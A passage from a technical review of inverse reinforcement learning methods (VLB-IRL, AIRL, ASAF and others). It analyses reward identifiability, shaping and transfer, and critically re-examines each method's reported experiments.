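The expert's action ranks first in every state, so the condition of Theorem 3 holds. But all the logits are negative, and a longer path adds up more of them. Under logit C, *take* has a return of −0.85, while the expert's full path has −2.78. The exact VLB-IRL solution ranks paths in the same order, so a learner that maximises it will take the 1 and end the episode. The action with the highest advantage relative to an arbitrary V is the best single step for those values, but it may not be the best course of action.

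An ideal classifier could not produce this table. Expert and learner frequencies both sum to 1, so at least one pair must be at least as common in the expert's data as in the learner's and score 0.5 or more. Early in training, however, a similar pattern can arise on the pairs the learner visits. Kostrikov and colleagues observed this with the logit reward. The classifier easily recognises an untrained learner, so most of the learner's rewards are negative, and the learner often ends the episode early to avoid more negative rewards.

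They remedy this by treating the end of an episode as a state with its own learned reward, so stopping is no longer automatically worth zero. Gui and Doshi describe no such adjustment, and the values in the VLB-IRL reward don't provide one, because they cancel along every path. Gui and Doshi also state that the method is not guaranteed to converge to the optimum.

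## Does the method work in experiments, and with imperfect demonstrators?

In Gui and Doshi's experiments, VLB-IRL comes close to good demonstrators and beats weaker ones on three of five tasks. The experiments don't show whether the advantage is responsible, because every run uses it. The advantage also can't correct for weak demonstrators on its own, because the method computes it from a reward learned from their flawed actions.

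### Scores with good demonstrators

Gui and Doshi used five control tasks. In LunarLander the learner lands a spacecraft, and in Hopper, Walker2d, HalfCheetah and Ant it moves a simulated robot forward. The demonstrators were pre-trained agents from a public library, and each learner used the same algorithm as its demonstrator. They trained each method with five random seeds, which fix the chance events of a training run. For each seed, they saved the model with the highest return, and they tested these models on 50 episodes.

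The experiments compare VLB-IRL with GAIL, AIRL and three other methods. f-IRL learns a reward by making the learner visit states as often as the expert does. IQ-Learn learns a single Q function that contains both the policy and the reward. EBIL, which appears only in the tests with weaker demonstrators, rewards the learner for staying where the expert's data are dense. The table shows average returns under each task's true reward, which the learner is never given.

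| Task | Best other method | VLB-IRL | Demonstrator |
|---|---|---|---|
| LunarLander | 256 (GAIL) | 268 | 267 |
| Hopper | 3524 (IQ-Learn) | 3588 | 3606 |
| Walker2d | 4720 (IQ-Learn) | 4780 | 4836 |
| HalfCheetah | 9619 (f-IRL) | 9678 | 9715 |
| Ant | 5321 (GAIL) | 5422 | 5547 |

VLB-IRL scores higher than every other learner on every task, but its lead on the four robot tasks is only 0.6 to 1.8 per cent of the demonstrator's return. Several methods score close to the demonstrator on these tasks, so a better method has little room to score higher.

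It is also unclear how reliable the small leads are. Gui and Doshi used t-tests at the 0.01 level but don't give the sample size. On HalfCheetah, VLB-IRL leads f-IRL by 59 points, with standard deviations of 77 and 90. This lead is significant if the sample is the 50 test episodes (t ≈ 3.5), but not if it is the five seeds (t ≈ 1.1). The seeds are the better sample, because many episodes from one trained model don't show how another training run would turn out.

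The comparison with AIRL is the least fair. AIRL can't use TD3, so on the robots Gui and Doshi ran it with SAC while the other methods used TD3. It reached between 52 and 79 per cent of the demonstrator's return there, and 90 per cent on the lander, where no method used TD3. Some of AIRL's deficit may therefore come from the learning algorithm rather than from how it infers the reward. This matters because AIRL also uses an advantage, which makes it the most relevant comparison. The tests with weaker demonstrators don't include AIRL.

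### Robots that assist a person

The differences are larger in Assistive Gym, a simulator in which a robot arm helps a person. Gui and Doshi trained an expert with SAC on three tasks and recorded 50 episodes of each. The robot gets a positive reward only after it completes the task.

| Task | Random policy | IQ-Learn (best other method) | VLB-IRL | Demonstrator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feeding | −106 | −30 | 88 | 118 |
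| Bed bathing | −21 | −2 | 11 | 68 |
| Scratching an itch | −32 | −15 | 12 | 62 |

VLB-IRL closes 87 per cent of the gap between the random policy and the demonstrator on feeding, 36 per cent on bed bathing and 47 per cent on scratching, compared with 34, 21 and 18 per cent for IQ-Learn. These are the best results in the paper, and they come from tasks with delayed rewards, where long-run value should matter most. But VLB-IRL is still far from the demonstrator on bed bathing and scratching.

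Gui and Doshi write that only VLB-IRL achieves the goal, but they report no success rates. On scratching, its average of 12 has a standard deviation of 24, which suggests it succeeds in some episodes and fails in others.

### Scores with weaker demonstrators

Gui and Doshi recorded the noisy demonstrations from agents trained with weaker algorithms. They used PPO for the robots and A2C, a simpler actor-critic algorithm, for the lander.

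| Task | Best other method | VLB-IRL | Weaker demonstrator |
|---|---|---|---|
| LunarLander | 239 (EBIL) | 238 | 241 |
| Hopper | 2644 (GAIL) | 2786 | 2410 |
| Walker2d | 3613 (IQ-Learn) | 3695 | 3874 |
| HalfCheetah | 3202 (IQ-Learn) | 3376 | 2949 |
| Ant | 4739 (IQ-Learn) | 5125 | 4588 |

In the reported experiments, VLB-IRL outperforms the demonstrator by 15.6 per cent on Hopper, 14.4 per cent on HalfCheetah and 11.7 per cent on Ant, but scores slightly below it on LunarLander and Walker2d.

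A learner can beat its demonstrator without using the advantage function. IQ-Learn also beats the demonstrator on Hopper, HalfCheetah and Ant, by 3 to 9 per cent, and GAIL beats it by 10 per cent on Hopper. On Ant, the demonstrator's returns have a standard deviation of 1258, compared with 122 for VLB-IRL, so part of the gain may come from avoiding occasional failures. That can't explain the gains on Hopper, where the demonstrator's standard deviation is only 10.

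The gains are also small next to what a good demonstrator achieves. On HalfCheetah, the weaker demonstrator gets 30 per cent of the better one's return. VLB-IRL makes up only 6 per cent of the difference there, compared with 31 per cent on Hopper and 56 per cent on Ant.

Saving the model with the highest return may have helped every method here. Gui and Doshi don't say which reward they used to measure that return. If it was the true reward, the selection used information that an IRL learner doesn't have. Suppose a learner's true return swings between 2400 and 2800 during training. Selecting by true return always keeps a model near 2800, even if all the models score the same under the learned reward. Keeping only the best model also hides unstable training, such as the growing values described in the previous section.

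### The missing comparison

VLB-IRL differs from the other methods in its use of the advantage, its separate reward network, its buffer of old behaviour and its objective. Any of these differences could explain its scores. The direct test of the advantage would be to run the same algorithm with V set to zero everywhere, so that the per-step score becomes σ(r), the sigmoid of the plain reward. Gui and Doshi report no such run.

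The two versions may differ little, since the critic's values cancel if the reward network matches the classifier exactly. The critic could still make training easier or harder. A third run, with values from an unrelated policy, would show whether any benefit comes from the critic's knowledge of the task. The three runs would differ by only one line of code.

*ConTraIRL* (Gui, Doshi and Banerjee, 2026) includes this kind of test for a later method, which learns separate representations of an environment's physics and the agent's goal. Merging the two lowers the learner's return on Ant from 0.93 to 0.27 of the expert's. This result directly supports separating them, but VLB-IRL's use of the advantage has no such support.

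VLB-IRL appears to have remained a preprint, with no public code or independent replication. Its creators neither cite it nor use it as a baseline in their later work on transferring rewards.

### A good policy does not prove a good reward

All the scores above measure the learner's policy, which isn't enough to judge the reward. For example, GAIL scores 5321 on Ant, close to VLB-IRL's 5422, but ends without a usable reward.

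Gui and Doshi also track the *inverse learning error*, which is the distance between the state values of the expert's policy and those of the learner's. It falls during training, and they conclude that the learned reward is approaching the true one. But the error is zero whenever the learner behaves like the expert, whatever reward it has learned. In the three-state example, a reward of 1 for each of the expert's actions and 0 for everything else would produce an error of zero, even though *collect* is actually worth ten times as much as *take*.

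A stronger test is to fix the learned reward and train a new policy from scratch in a changed environment. In *Inversely Learning Transferable Rewards via Abstracted States*, Gui and Doshi (2025) ran this test on TraIRL, a method that doesn't use the advantage to learn its reward. TraIRL learned a reward from two feeding tasks, one with a person who sits still and one with a person who has tremors. They then used that reward to train a new policy on a scratching task.

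| Method | Feeding, still | Feeding, tremors | Scratching (new task) |
|---|---|---|---|
| I2L | 9.3 | 9.1 | −10.1 |
| TraIRL | 8.3 | 9.6 | −3.8 |
| Expert | 11.3 | 12.8 | −1.2 |

I2L, an earlier method designed for changes in an environment's physics, does about as well as TraIRL on feeding but much worse on scratching. Scores on the original tasks therefore don't show how well a reward transfers. (The returns are on a different scale from the 2023 results.)

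The 2025 paper also reports a correlation of 0.86 between the learned and true rewards on the scratching task. A high correlation is encouraging, but a low one would not prove the learned reward wrong, because shaping can lower the correlation. In the three-state example, the original and shaped rewards (Φ = V*) have a correlation of only 0.29 over the six actions, although both lead to the same optimal behaviour. A distance that ignores shaping, such as the one Gleave, Dennis and colleagues defined, would avoid this problem.

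### Why the advantage can't find the mistakes alone

If the true reward were known, the advantage would be a very good way to find the mistakes in a demonstration. For example, a demonstrator who invests and then quits has advantages of 0 and −7, so quitting is clearly the mistake. But VLB-IRL has to learn the reward from the demonstrations. It trains its classifier to label every recorded action as the expert's, including the mistakes, and then computes the advantage from the learned reward.

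Whether this works depends on how often the demonstrator makes the mistake. Suppose the demonstrator always invests, but quits in some runs and waits and collects in the others, while the learner still acts at random. The table shows the outputs C of the best possible classifier and the optimal advantages under the reward logit C, which ranks policies the same way as the exact VLB-IRL solution.

| Runs in which the demonstrator quits | C for *wait* | C for *quit* | A* for *wait* | A* for *quit* |
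|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.68 | 0.19 | 0 | −3.5 |
| 50% | 0.58 | 0.58 | 0 | −0.9 |
| 70% | 0.48 | 0.68 | −0.3 | 0 |

At 10 per cent, the learned advantage correctly marks *quit* as a mistake. At 50 per cent, the classifier gives *wait* and *quit* the same output, but *wait* still has the higher long-run value because it leads to *collect*, which also looks like the expert's behaviour. Above about 66 per cent, the learned advantage marks *wait* as the mistake instead. The true advantage of *quit* is −7 in all three rows.

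A learner can therefore correct occasional errors from the demonstrations alone, but it may mistake a habitual error for a preference. Gui and Doshi's weaker demonstrators mostly test habitual errors, because each one is a single agent that learned the task less well. Gui and Doshi did not test demonstrations with errors at known steps, so it is unclear whether the learned advantage can identify those errors.

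### A limit on each demonstrator's shortfall

One way to avoid this circularity is to tell the learner how good each demonstrator is. Kim and colleagues do this with ε, the declared limit on each demonstrator's shortfall. They find all the rewards under which one demonstrator stays within its limit, then keep only those under which all the demonstrators do.

In the three-state example, the demonstrator who invests and quits falls 6.3 short of the optimal return. With the limit ε set to 6.3, the original reward stays in the set. With ε = 0, quitting would have to be optimal, which excludes the original reward. A very large ε keeps the original reward but excludes few others. The limit should therefore be at least as large as the demonstrator's actual shortfall, but small enough to exclude other rewards.

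Adding a demonstrator can never enlarge the set. Kim and colleagues prove that it makes the set strictly smaller if

ε < α / N

where N is the number of state-action pairs that earlier demonstrators visited and α is the share of the new demonstrator's visits that fall outside them. If α = 0.2 and N = 100, ε has to be below 0.002, on a scale where all the rewards are non-negative and sum to 1. This condition is strict, but the set can also shrink without it.

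They also limit the error in the remaining rewards, measured by how far the truly optimal policy's return falls below the best possible return under any of them. This error is small if some mixture of the demonstrators has a low ε and visits states and actions about as often as the optimal policy does. It can also be small when no demonstrator is nearly optimal, as long as every badly wrong reward violates at least one demonstrator's limit.

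Even so, a constant reward always stays in the set. Kim and colleagues therefore use a second piece of outside information, a baseline policy that they assume is much worse than the demonstrators. They choose the reward in the set that gives the demonstrators the largest lead over the baseline.

Both experiments used a 20 × 20 grid with 20 hidden shortcuts. In the first, each new demonstrator knew one more shortcut than the last, so the twentieth was optimal. In the second, each demonstrator knew only one shortcut, a different one each time. The table gives the average error, as defined above, over 20 random maps. The comparison method is maximum entropy IRL, which fits a single reward to all the demonstrations and tends to give frequent actions a high reward.

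| Experiment | Method | 1 demonstrator | 20 demonstrators |
|---|---|---|---|
| Increasing skill | Kim and colleagues | 0.428 | 0.002 |
| Increasing skill | Maximum entropy | 0.594 | 0.330 |
| One shortcut each | Kim and colleagues | 0.389 | 0.043 |
| One shortcut each | Maximum entropy | 0.564 | 0.550 |

In the second experiment, no demonstrator is close to optimal, but the new method finds a nearly correct reward from their combined demonstrations. Maximum entropy IRL barely improves because most demonstrators ignore each shortcut, and it incorrectly treats this common habit as a preference, as in the 70 per cent row above. These results measure the learned reward itself, unlike the scores in the VLB-IRL experiments.

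A second test used Qwen2.5, a language model with 1.5 billion parameters, on arithmetic problems that require up to five calls to tools such as addition and division. Each of five demonstrators could use one tool correctly and made dummy calls for the others. Kim and colleagues trained the model to output an advantage directly, without a separate reward and value, and checked how often it ranked a perfect solution above one with at most one wrong call. It did so in 64 per cent of cases with one demonstrator and 75 per cent with five. Averaged over all numbers of demonstrators, it scored 70 per cent, while maximum entropy IRL scored 32 per cent, which is worse than guessing.

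An advantage can therefore be useful with imperfect demonstrators when something other than their actions constrains it. If nobody knows what limits to set on it, Kim and colleagues suggest starting with loose ones and tightening them gradually while monitoring performance on validation data, but that again requires a way to judge performance.

### A known distribution of returns

*Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Matching of Optimality Profiles* (Haug, Ovinnikov and Bykovets, 2020) uses an *optimality profile*, a histogram of how good the demonstrated behaviour was. A human judge might supply this histogram instead of scoring every step. The method looks for a reward that produces the same histogram on the demonstrations. It measures the mismatch by the Wasserstein distance, which is roughly how far one has to move the mass of one histogram to turn it into the other.

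The histogram can describe single-step rewards or discounted returns from each step onward. Haug and colleagues use an example to show why returns are better. In a large grid, one square has a reward of 10, another has a reward of −10 and the rest have rewards of about 0. An agent that heads for the good square and one that heads for the bad square both spend nearly all their time on squares with rewards of about 0, so their reward histograms look almost the same, but their return histograms differ clearly when γ is close to 1. The learned reward was also more accurate in the experiments when the histogram used a higher γ.

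A histogram alone doesn't determine which steps were good. In the three-state example, if a judge reports that half the recorded continuations from M are worth 9 and half are worth 2, the learner still can't infer whether the better half came from waiting or quitting. Haug and colleagues therefore add 10 to 50 ranked pairs of trajectories and the actual returns of fewer than ten trajectories. The method needs fewer pairs to reach the same accuracy with the histogram than without it.

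One experiment tested the method on LunarLander, using 20,000 steps from 100 agents of low to medium skill. A policy trained on the learned reward hovered over the landing area without landing. Adding three trajectories from a nearly optimal agent produced a policy that landed and slightly outperformed the best demonstration. GAIL failed to find a good policy from the same mixed data.

This is a harder test than Gui and Doshi's noisy version of LunarLander, because their weaker demonstrator still solves the task. It averages a return of 241, and LunarLander counts as solved at an average above 200.

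Haug and colleagues computed their histograms from the true reward instead of asking people. The method tolerated small random errors in the returns, but larger ones made the learned reward less accurate. They left the question of how to obtain such histograms from human experts to future work.

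## How does adversarial inverse reinforcement learning separate the reward from the advantage?

Adversarial inverse reinforcement learning (AIRL) separates the reward from the advantage by building its classifier from two learned functions, one meant to become the reward and the other the state value. Fu and colleagues proved that this recovers the true reward up to a constant, but only in deterministic problems whose reward depends on the state alone. Unlike VLB-IRL and GAIL, AIRL also keeps a usable signal when the classifier's output settles at 0.5.

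### The advantage inside the classifier

An ordinary classifier network can output any probability for a state-action pair. AIRL restricts the output to the form

C(s,a) = exp(f(s,a)) / (exp(f(s,a)) + π(a|s))

where f is a learned score and π is the learner's current policy. AIRL computes π(a|s) directly from the policy, so training the classifier changes only f.

Kang (2026), in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II*, derives this form by comparing whole trajectories. The optimal classifier's logit is the log of the ratio between a trajectory's probability under the expert and its probability under the learner. Suppose the expert's probability is proportional to the product of the transition probabilities and the exponential of the summed scores f(s,a). The learner's probability is the product of the same transition probabilities and its action probabilities π(a|s). The transition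 probabilities cancel in the ratio, so the logit is the sum of f(s,a) − log π(a|s) over the steps, plus a constant.

An earlier method, GAN-GCL, classified whole trajectories in this way. In the experiments of Fu and colleagues it learned very poorly, because estimates from whole trajectories have high variance. AIRL therefore takes the contribution of a single step as its logit:

logit C(s,a) = f(s,a) − log π(a|s)

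Once the learner matches the expert, the classifier's best output is 0.5 everywhere, so its logit, f(s,a) − log π(a|s), is zero. Then f(s,a) = log π(a|s), where π is now the expert's policy too. If the expert maximises reward plus entropy at temperature 1, log π is the soft advantage. In the three-state example, f still distinguishes the two actions, at −0.002 for *invest* and −6.103 for *take*, although the classifier outputs 0.5 for both.

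In AIRL, the learner's reward is the discriminator's logit, f − log π. The sum of this reward over an episode is the return under f plus a bonus for randomness. Maximizing that sum makes log π a soft advantage.

Before the learner matches the expert, f also depends on how often the learner reaches each state, because subtracting log π corrects only for how often it picks an action once there. In the three-state example with a random learner, adding log 0.5 to the logits of the best classifier's outputs gives f values of −0.54 for *invest*, 0.15 for *wait* and 0.85 for *collect*. These values should all be close to zero, because the expert takes all three actions almost every time.

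The score is also hard to learn for actions that the expert avoids. An f of −10 for *leave* means the expert leaves about once in 22,000 visits to G, so few datasets contain such a step. Most of the information about bad actions comes from the learner's early mistakes. Fu and colleagues observed that the reward can "forget" the signal it gave earlier policies, so they trained the classifier on learner samples from the previous 20 rounds. VLB-IRL uses its buffer in much the same way.

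### Why the advantage is an entangled reward

If an agent receives log π(a|s) as its reward, where π is an expert's policy, plus the usual entropy bonus, it will reproduce that policy. The soft value of every state is log Σₐ π(a|s) = log 1 = 0, so future states don't affect which action the agent prefers. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, a review that compares IRL with its counterpart in economics, call log π a trivial estimator of the reward. Anyone who can estimate how often the expert takes each action can compute it without a classifier or a learner. It fits the behaviour perfectly but is generally not the expert's reward.

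Fu and colleagues call this reward *entangled*, because it contains the transitions of the training environment. In a deterministic problem, the soft advantage is

r(s,a) + γV(s′) − V(s)

where s′ is the state that a led to during training. This is the true reward with potential-based shaping. Shaping leaves the optimal policies unchanged as long as the agent really arrives in s′. If the action leads somewhere else in a new environment, the learned reward still credits it with the value of the old destination.

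Suppose that waiting in M now ends the episode instead of leading to G. Under the true reward, the agent should take the reward of 1 in S, since investing and then quitting returns only 0.8. But f is still about 0 for *invest* and *wait*, −6.1 for *take* and −7 for *quit*. An agent trained on f therefore invests and waits, and its true return is −1.

A *disentangled* reward produces the same optimal policy as the true reward under every set of transitions being considered. Fu and colleagues prove that if the true reward depends only on the state, any reward that is disentangled for all possible transitions must also depend only on the state.

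### Splitting the score

Their remedy is to give f a fixed structure:

f(s,a,s′) = g(s) + γh(s′) − h(s)

The function g depends only on the current state, so it can't encode where an action led in the training environment. Differences between actions must come from h(s′). After training, the user keeps g, discards h, and trains a new policy on g in the new environment.

To see why g should be the reward, suppose f has reached the soft advantage. For every possible move from s to s′,

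g(s) + γh(s′) − h(s) = r(s) + γV(s′) − V(s)

One solution is g = r and h = V. To look for others, write δ = g − r and Δ = h − V for the errors. The equation becomes

δ(s) − Δ(s) + γΔ(s′) = 0

If two different states can follow s, Δ must have the same value in both, because nothing else in the equation changes. Fu and colleagues call two such states *linked*, as are any states connected by a chain of such pairs. The *decomposability condition* requires every state to be linked to every other, which makes Δ a constant c. Kang derives the exact error that remains, with h = V + c and g = r + (1 − γ)c.

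The constant in g is harmless if all episodes have the same length, but it can change the optimal policy if they don't.

The structured score also requires the next state as an input. *Hybrid-AIRL* (2025) keeps the unrestricted state-action form because the actual next state is unavailable in many offline or partially observable problems.

### When the split fails

The proof assumes that the true reward depends only on the state, transitions are deterministic, the states are linked, and the classifier is optimal against a learner that matches the expert. Kang shows that shaping makes the reward ambiguous again if any one of these assumptions fails.

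If the true reward depends on the action, g(s) can't represent it. In the three-state example, *collect* and *leave* both end the episode from G, so the structured f is the same for both, although the expert's log-probabilities for them differ by 10. Letting g depend on the action fixes this, but then f no longer separates the reward from the advantage, because any h fits if g(s,a) is adjusted to match. With h = 0, g is log π again.

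Random transitions cause two difficulties. First, as in VLB-IRL, the score depends on where the agent lands but its target doesn't, so the two can match only on average. Second, matching on average may not determine h. Suppose one action leads to X or Y with equal probability and another always leads to Z. If h is too high by 1 in X and too low by 1 in Y, the average of h over next states is still correct for both actions, so the error can't be detected from data at this state. Some later variants of AIRL replace h(s′) with its average under a learned transition model. According to Kang, this removes the first difficulty but not the second.

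The decomposability condition is easy to violate. Fu and colleagues illustrate entangled rewards with a small loop in which the agent moves from S to either A or B and then returns to S. A and B are linked because both can follow S, but S is linked to neither because no state leads both to S and to one of the others. If the original rewards are 0 in S, +1 in A and −1 in B, rewards of 10 in S, −8 in A and −10 in B therefore explain the same behaviour at γ = 0.9, even though they depend only on the state.

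Now suppose a new environment also lets the agent stay in S. Looping through A is still best under the true reward, but under the other reward, staying is worth 10/(1 − 0.9) = 100 and looping is worth only 14.7, so an agent that maximizes the other reward stays in S forever and earns no true reward. If the training environment had already allowed the agent to stay in S, all three states would have been linked and the other reward would not have fitted.

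### Transfer tests

Fu and colleagues first tested AIRL on randomly generated problems with 16 states and 4 actions, in which any action taken in one particular state earned a reward of 1. The state-only version recovered the true reward up to a constant, and the state-action version recovered a shaped advantage. They then drew new transition dynamics and trained new policies on each recovered reward. Policies trained on the state-only reward were optimal, while those trained on the state-action reward did only slightly better than acting at random.

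The randomly drawn transition matrices probably made the moves random, in which case the proof doesn't cover this result. Kang's analysis suggests why the method could still work. Sixteen states with four actions each give 48 equations for the 15 unknown differences in Δ, which is usually more than enough to force Δ to be constant.

The second test moved a wall in a maze. During training, the agent had to pass the wall on the left, and afterwards it had to pass on the right. Only state-only AIRL reached the goal consistently. The state-action rewards encouraged the agent to take the old path, which was now blocked.

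The third test changed the agent's body. AIRL learned a reward from a simulated four-legged ant running forwards, and Fu and colleagues then shrank and disabled the ant's two front legs. A new policy trained on the state-only reward turned the ant to face forwards and crawled with the hind legs. It scored 130.3, compared with 315.5 for a policy trained on the true reward and −58.8 for the original GAIL policy, which was transferred without retraining. AIRL's reward was therefore far more useful than the copied policy, but training on it achieved only 41 per cent of the score achieved with the true reward.

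In *Adversarial Imitation via Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Qureshi, Boots and Yip (2018) repeated the maze and ant tests with their own implementation and added a method called EAIRL.

| Reward used to train the new policy | Maze | Ant with two disabled legs |
|---|---|---|
| AIRL, state-action | −19.3 | 46.1 |
| AIRL, state-only | −8.1 | 175.5 |
| EAIRL, state-action | −7.0 | 348.4 |
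| True reward | −5.0 | 432.7 |

State-only AIRL again reached 41 per cent of the true reward's score on the ant, which makes the result of Fu and colleagues more credible. The state-action version reached 11 per cent. Qureshi and colleagues attribute the remaining gap to the true reward's penalty on large joint forces, which a state-only reward can't represent. Their ant moved aggressively and sometimes flipped over.

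EAIRL does better with a reward that depends on the action. This seems to contradict the theory, but EAIRL constrains its potential by training it to measure *empowerment*, roughly how much the agent's actions influence what happens next. Fixing the potential removes the ambiguity, but the remaining reward is the true one only if empowerment equals the state value up to a constant. There is no general reason for that to hold, so the evidence for EAIRL is its scores on these two tasks.

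The architecture may also have helped AIRL. In the maze and ant tests, Fu and colleagues used a linear function for g and a neural network for h. A linear g has little capacity to absorb shaping, whatever its inputs, so the tests don't show how much of AIRL's success comes from the state-only restriction.

The restriction also makes imitation worse where the reward depends on the action. On the running robot HalfCheetah, Fu and colleagues report a return of 1840 for state-action AIRL and 892 for state-only AIRL, with the expert at 1811. Qureshi and colleagues report corresponding scores of 1826 and 121. State-action AIRL is therefore the better choice when the only goal is to copy the expert in the same environment.

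### How this differs from VLB-IRL

AIRL and VLB-IRL solve similar equations. If the networks fit exactly, then

- AIRL: g(s) + γh(s′) − h(s) = logit C + log π(a|s)
- VLB-IRL: r(s,a) + γV(s′) − V(s) = logit C

VLB-IRL takes V from the critic, and its reward network can cancel those values. AIRL trains h together with g inside the classifier. Because g depends only on the current state, it can't cancel γh(s′), and h has to account for the expert's preferences between actions.

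The term log π matters most at the end of training. When logit C reaches zero, the right side of AIRL's equation still contains the expert's log-probabilities, whereas the right side of VLB-IRL's is zero. But log π requires a stochastic policy, which rules out TD3. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2024) tried TD3 inside AIRL in *Rethinking Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* and found that the gradients vanished.

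AIRL fell well short of the demonstrator when Gui and Doshi ran it with SAC on simulated robots. Zhang and colleagues also used SAC, on three of the same kinds of robot and a swimming one, and came close to the expert's performance. They updated the policy several times after each classifier update, to keep the classifier from improving too quickly relative to the policy, and used a very large demonstration set of a million steps. The two sets of scores aren't directly comparable, but they suggest that AIRL did poorly against VLB-IRL partly because of how it was run.

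### Does the learning algorithm affect transfer?

SAC appears to be a bad choice for learning a reward that has to work in a new environment. Zhang and colleagues tested five transfers: three between mazes with different walls, one to an ant with disabled legs and one to an ant with legs twice as long. Rewards that AIRL learned with SAC transferred poorly, while those it learned with PPO transferred well. Training the new policy with SAC on the PPO-learned rewards brought performance close to that of an agent trained on the true reward. Each result comes from five random seeds.

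Their explanation is less convincing than the result. They prove that if the expert maximises ordinary return while the SAC learner maximises return plus entropy, the recovered reward contains an extra term that depends on the expert's policy and hence on the training transitions. They conclude that PPO avoids this term. However, AIRL's reward of f − log π already includes an entropy bonus, so a PPO learner receives one too. SAC adds a second bonus, which may well worsen the problem, but the proof doesn't isolate that effect.

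A follow-up paper, *On Reward Transferability in Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Zhou and Zhou, 2024), instead attributes SAC's failure to the variance of off-policy learning, which uses data from older policies. The paper's calculation assumes that the algorithm reweights each old step by the ratio of its probabilities under the new and old policies. Standard SAC doesn't reweight steps this way, so the calculation doesn't explain its failure.

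Both papers also propose a replacement for the decomposability condition. The follow-up states that AIRL can recover the reward up to a constant if and only if the rank of P − I is one less than the number of states, where P is the matrix of transition probabilities under the optimal policy and I is the identity matrix. It then shows that large, randomly drawn matrices almost always satisfy this condition, and concludes that AIRL's framework does not cause poor transfer.

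The loop through S, A and B is a counterexample because its matrix P − I has the required rank, 2 for three states, but the misleading reward of 10, −8 and −10 still fits. The proof averages the equations over the policy's actions, which discards the comparisons between actions that identify h. It then sets the reward error to zero and solves, although it has to establish how large that error is. Linked states and Kang's condition on averages are therefore safer ways to judge whether a reward will transfer.

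### Using an action with a known reward

State-only rewards and deterministic transitions are rare in economics, where what people pay or gain usually depends on what they choose. Rawat and Rust describe an alternative from that field, which assumes that the reward of one action in each state is known. Kang calls this action an anchor action and shows that it identifies rewards that depend on both state and action if the expert's policy, the transitions and the discount factor are known.

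The three-state example shows how this works. Suppose the learner knows that *take* pays 1, *quit* pays 2 and *leave* pays 0. These actions end the episode, so their soft Q-values equal their rewards. Since log π = Q − V, the soft state values are

- V(S) = 1 + 6.103 = 7.103
- V(M) = 2 + 7.001 = 9.001
- V(G) = 0 + 10.000 = 10.000

The other rewards follow from r = log π + V(s) − γV(s′). For *invest*, this gives −0.002 + 7.103 − 0.9 × 9.001 = −1, the true reward. The same calculation gives 0 for *wait* and 10 for *collect*.

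The inferred rewards are correct only if the assumed reward for *quit* is correct. If the learner wrongly assumes that *quit* has a reward of 0, V(M) falls to 7.001, and the inferred rewards become 0.8 for *invest* and −2 for *wait*. These rewards explain the expert's behaviour just as well, so no amount of demonstration data from this environment would expose the mistake. Rawat and Rust warn that predictions about new environments may be wrong even though the model fits the observed choices perfectly.

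An anchor action can also replace AIRL's restrictions on the reward. In a 2026 application that Rawat and Rust describe, Lee and colleagues studied readers of serialised fiction, who can stop reading at any point. They set the reward for stopping, and the value of having stopped, to zero. This fixed h and let g depend on the action, which the researchers needed to predict how readers would respond to different prices. The anchor removes the ambiguity from shaping, but some error remains when transitions are random, because AIRL samples h(s′) and so matches the soft advantage only on average.

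## Can the advantage be read from the demonstrations without a separate critic?

It can, if the expert's choices are random in one particular way. An expert who maximises reward plus entropy at temperature 1 takes each action with probability exp(Q − V), as in Levine's model. Taking logarithms gives

log π(a|s) = Q(s,a) − V(s)

We can therefore estimate the soft advantage by counting the expert's choices. Suppose an expert in state S of the three-state example invests on 80 of 100 recorded visits and takes on the other 20. The estimated advantages are log 0.8 = −0.22 for *invest* and log 0.2 = −1.61 for *take*, so taking is worth about 1.39 less than investing in the long run.

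These advantages are relative to the expert's policy, so unlike those from VLB-IRL's critic, they don't depend on how well the learner would act afterwards.

At a temperature of α, the advantage is α log π. Demonstrations alone don't reveal α, because doubling both the rewards and the temperature leaves the expert's behavior unchanged. They therefore determine the advantage only up to a positive scale factor. The examples below use a temperature of 1 unless otherwise noted.

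### One advantage, many rewards

Rearranging the identity gives the reward:

r(s,a) = log π(a|s) + V(s) − γE[V(s′)]

The demonstrations supply log π but not V. Here are two rewards for state S that explain the same behaviour at γ = 0.9.

| Action | Expert's frequency | Reward if V(S) = V(M) = 0 | Reward if V(S) = 5 and V(M) = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| invest | 0.8 | −0.22 | −4.22 |
| take | 0.2 | −1.61 | 3.39 |

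In the last column, *take* has the higher immediate reward, but *invest* leads to a state worth 0.9 × 10 = 9. The long-run values, 4.78 for *invest* and 3.39 for *take*, again differ by 1.39, so the expert still invests 80 per cent of the time.

In *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021) consider a policy that gives every action a positive probability. They prove that, for any function v of the states, exactly one reward makes this policy optimal in the soft sense with v as its value function.

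The proof is short. Compute the reward from v, and let g(s) be the difference between the state's actual soft value and v(s). The soft value equation reduces to

exp(g(s)) = Σₐ π(a|s) exp(γE[g(s′)])

In the state where g is largest, the right side is at most exp(γg), so g ≤ γg and g can't be positive. In the state where g is smallest, the same argument shows that g can't be negative. The difference g is therefore zero everywhere.

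Skalse and colleagues show that a perfectly optimal expert reveals even less about the advantage than a soft one. Its demonstrations show which actions are best, but the advantage of every other action could be any negative number.

Observing the same expert under a second discount factor would help. In state M, the expert's log-odds of waiting over quitting are r(wait) + γV(G) − r(quit), which is 7 at γ = 0.9 and 3 at γ = 0.5. The log-odds fall by 4 when γ falls by 0.4, so V(G) must be 10. Cao and colleagues prove that demonstrations under two discount factors, or in two sufficiently different environments, determine the reward up to a constant, but demonstration data rarely include either.

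The open choice doesn't affect comparisons between policies in the same environment. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) proves that log π gives the same difference in value between any two policies as the true reward, because it is a shaped version of that reward. Kallus (2025) builds methods of statistical inference on this fact in *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models*.

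### A classifier made of two policies

Barde, Pineau and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Soft Advantage Fitting*, put the identity inside an adversarial classifier. AIRL's score f can be any number, and it equals log π only at the end of successful training. Their method, ASAF, replaces exp(f) with the action probabilities of a second policy, π̃. For a whole trajectory τ, the classifier is

C(τ) = Π π̃(a|s) / (Π π̃(a|s) + Π π(a|s))

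where the products run over the steps and π is the learner's current policy. Training repeats three steps.

1. Run π and record its trajectories.
2. Adjust π̃ so that the classifier separates these trajectories from the demonstrations.
3. Replace π with π̃.

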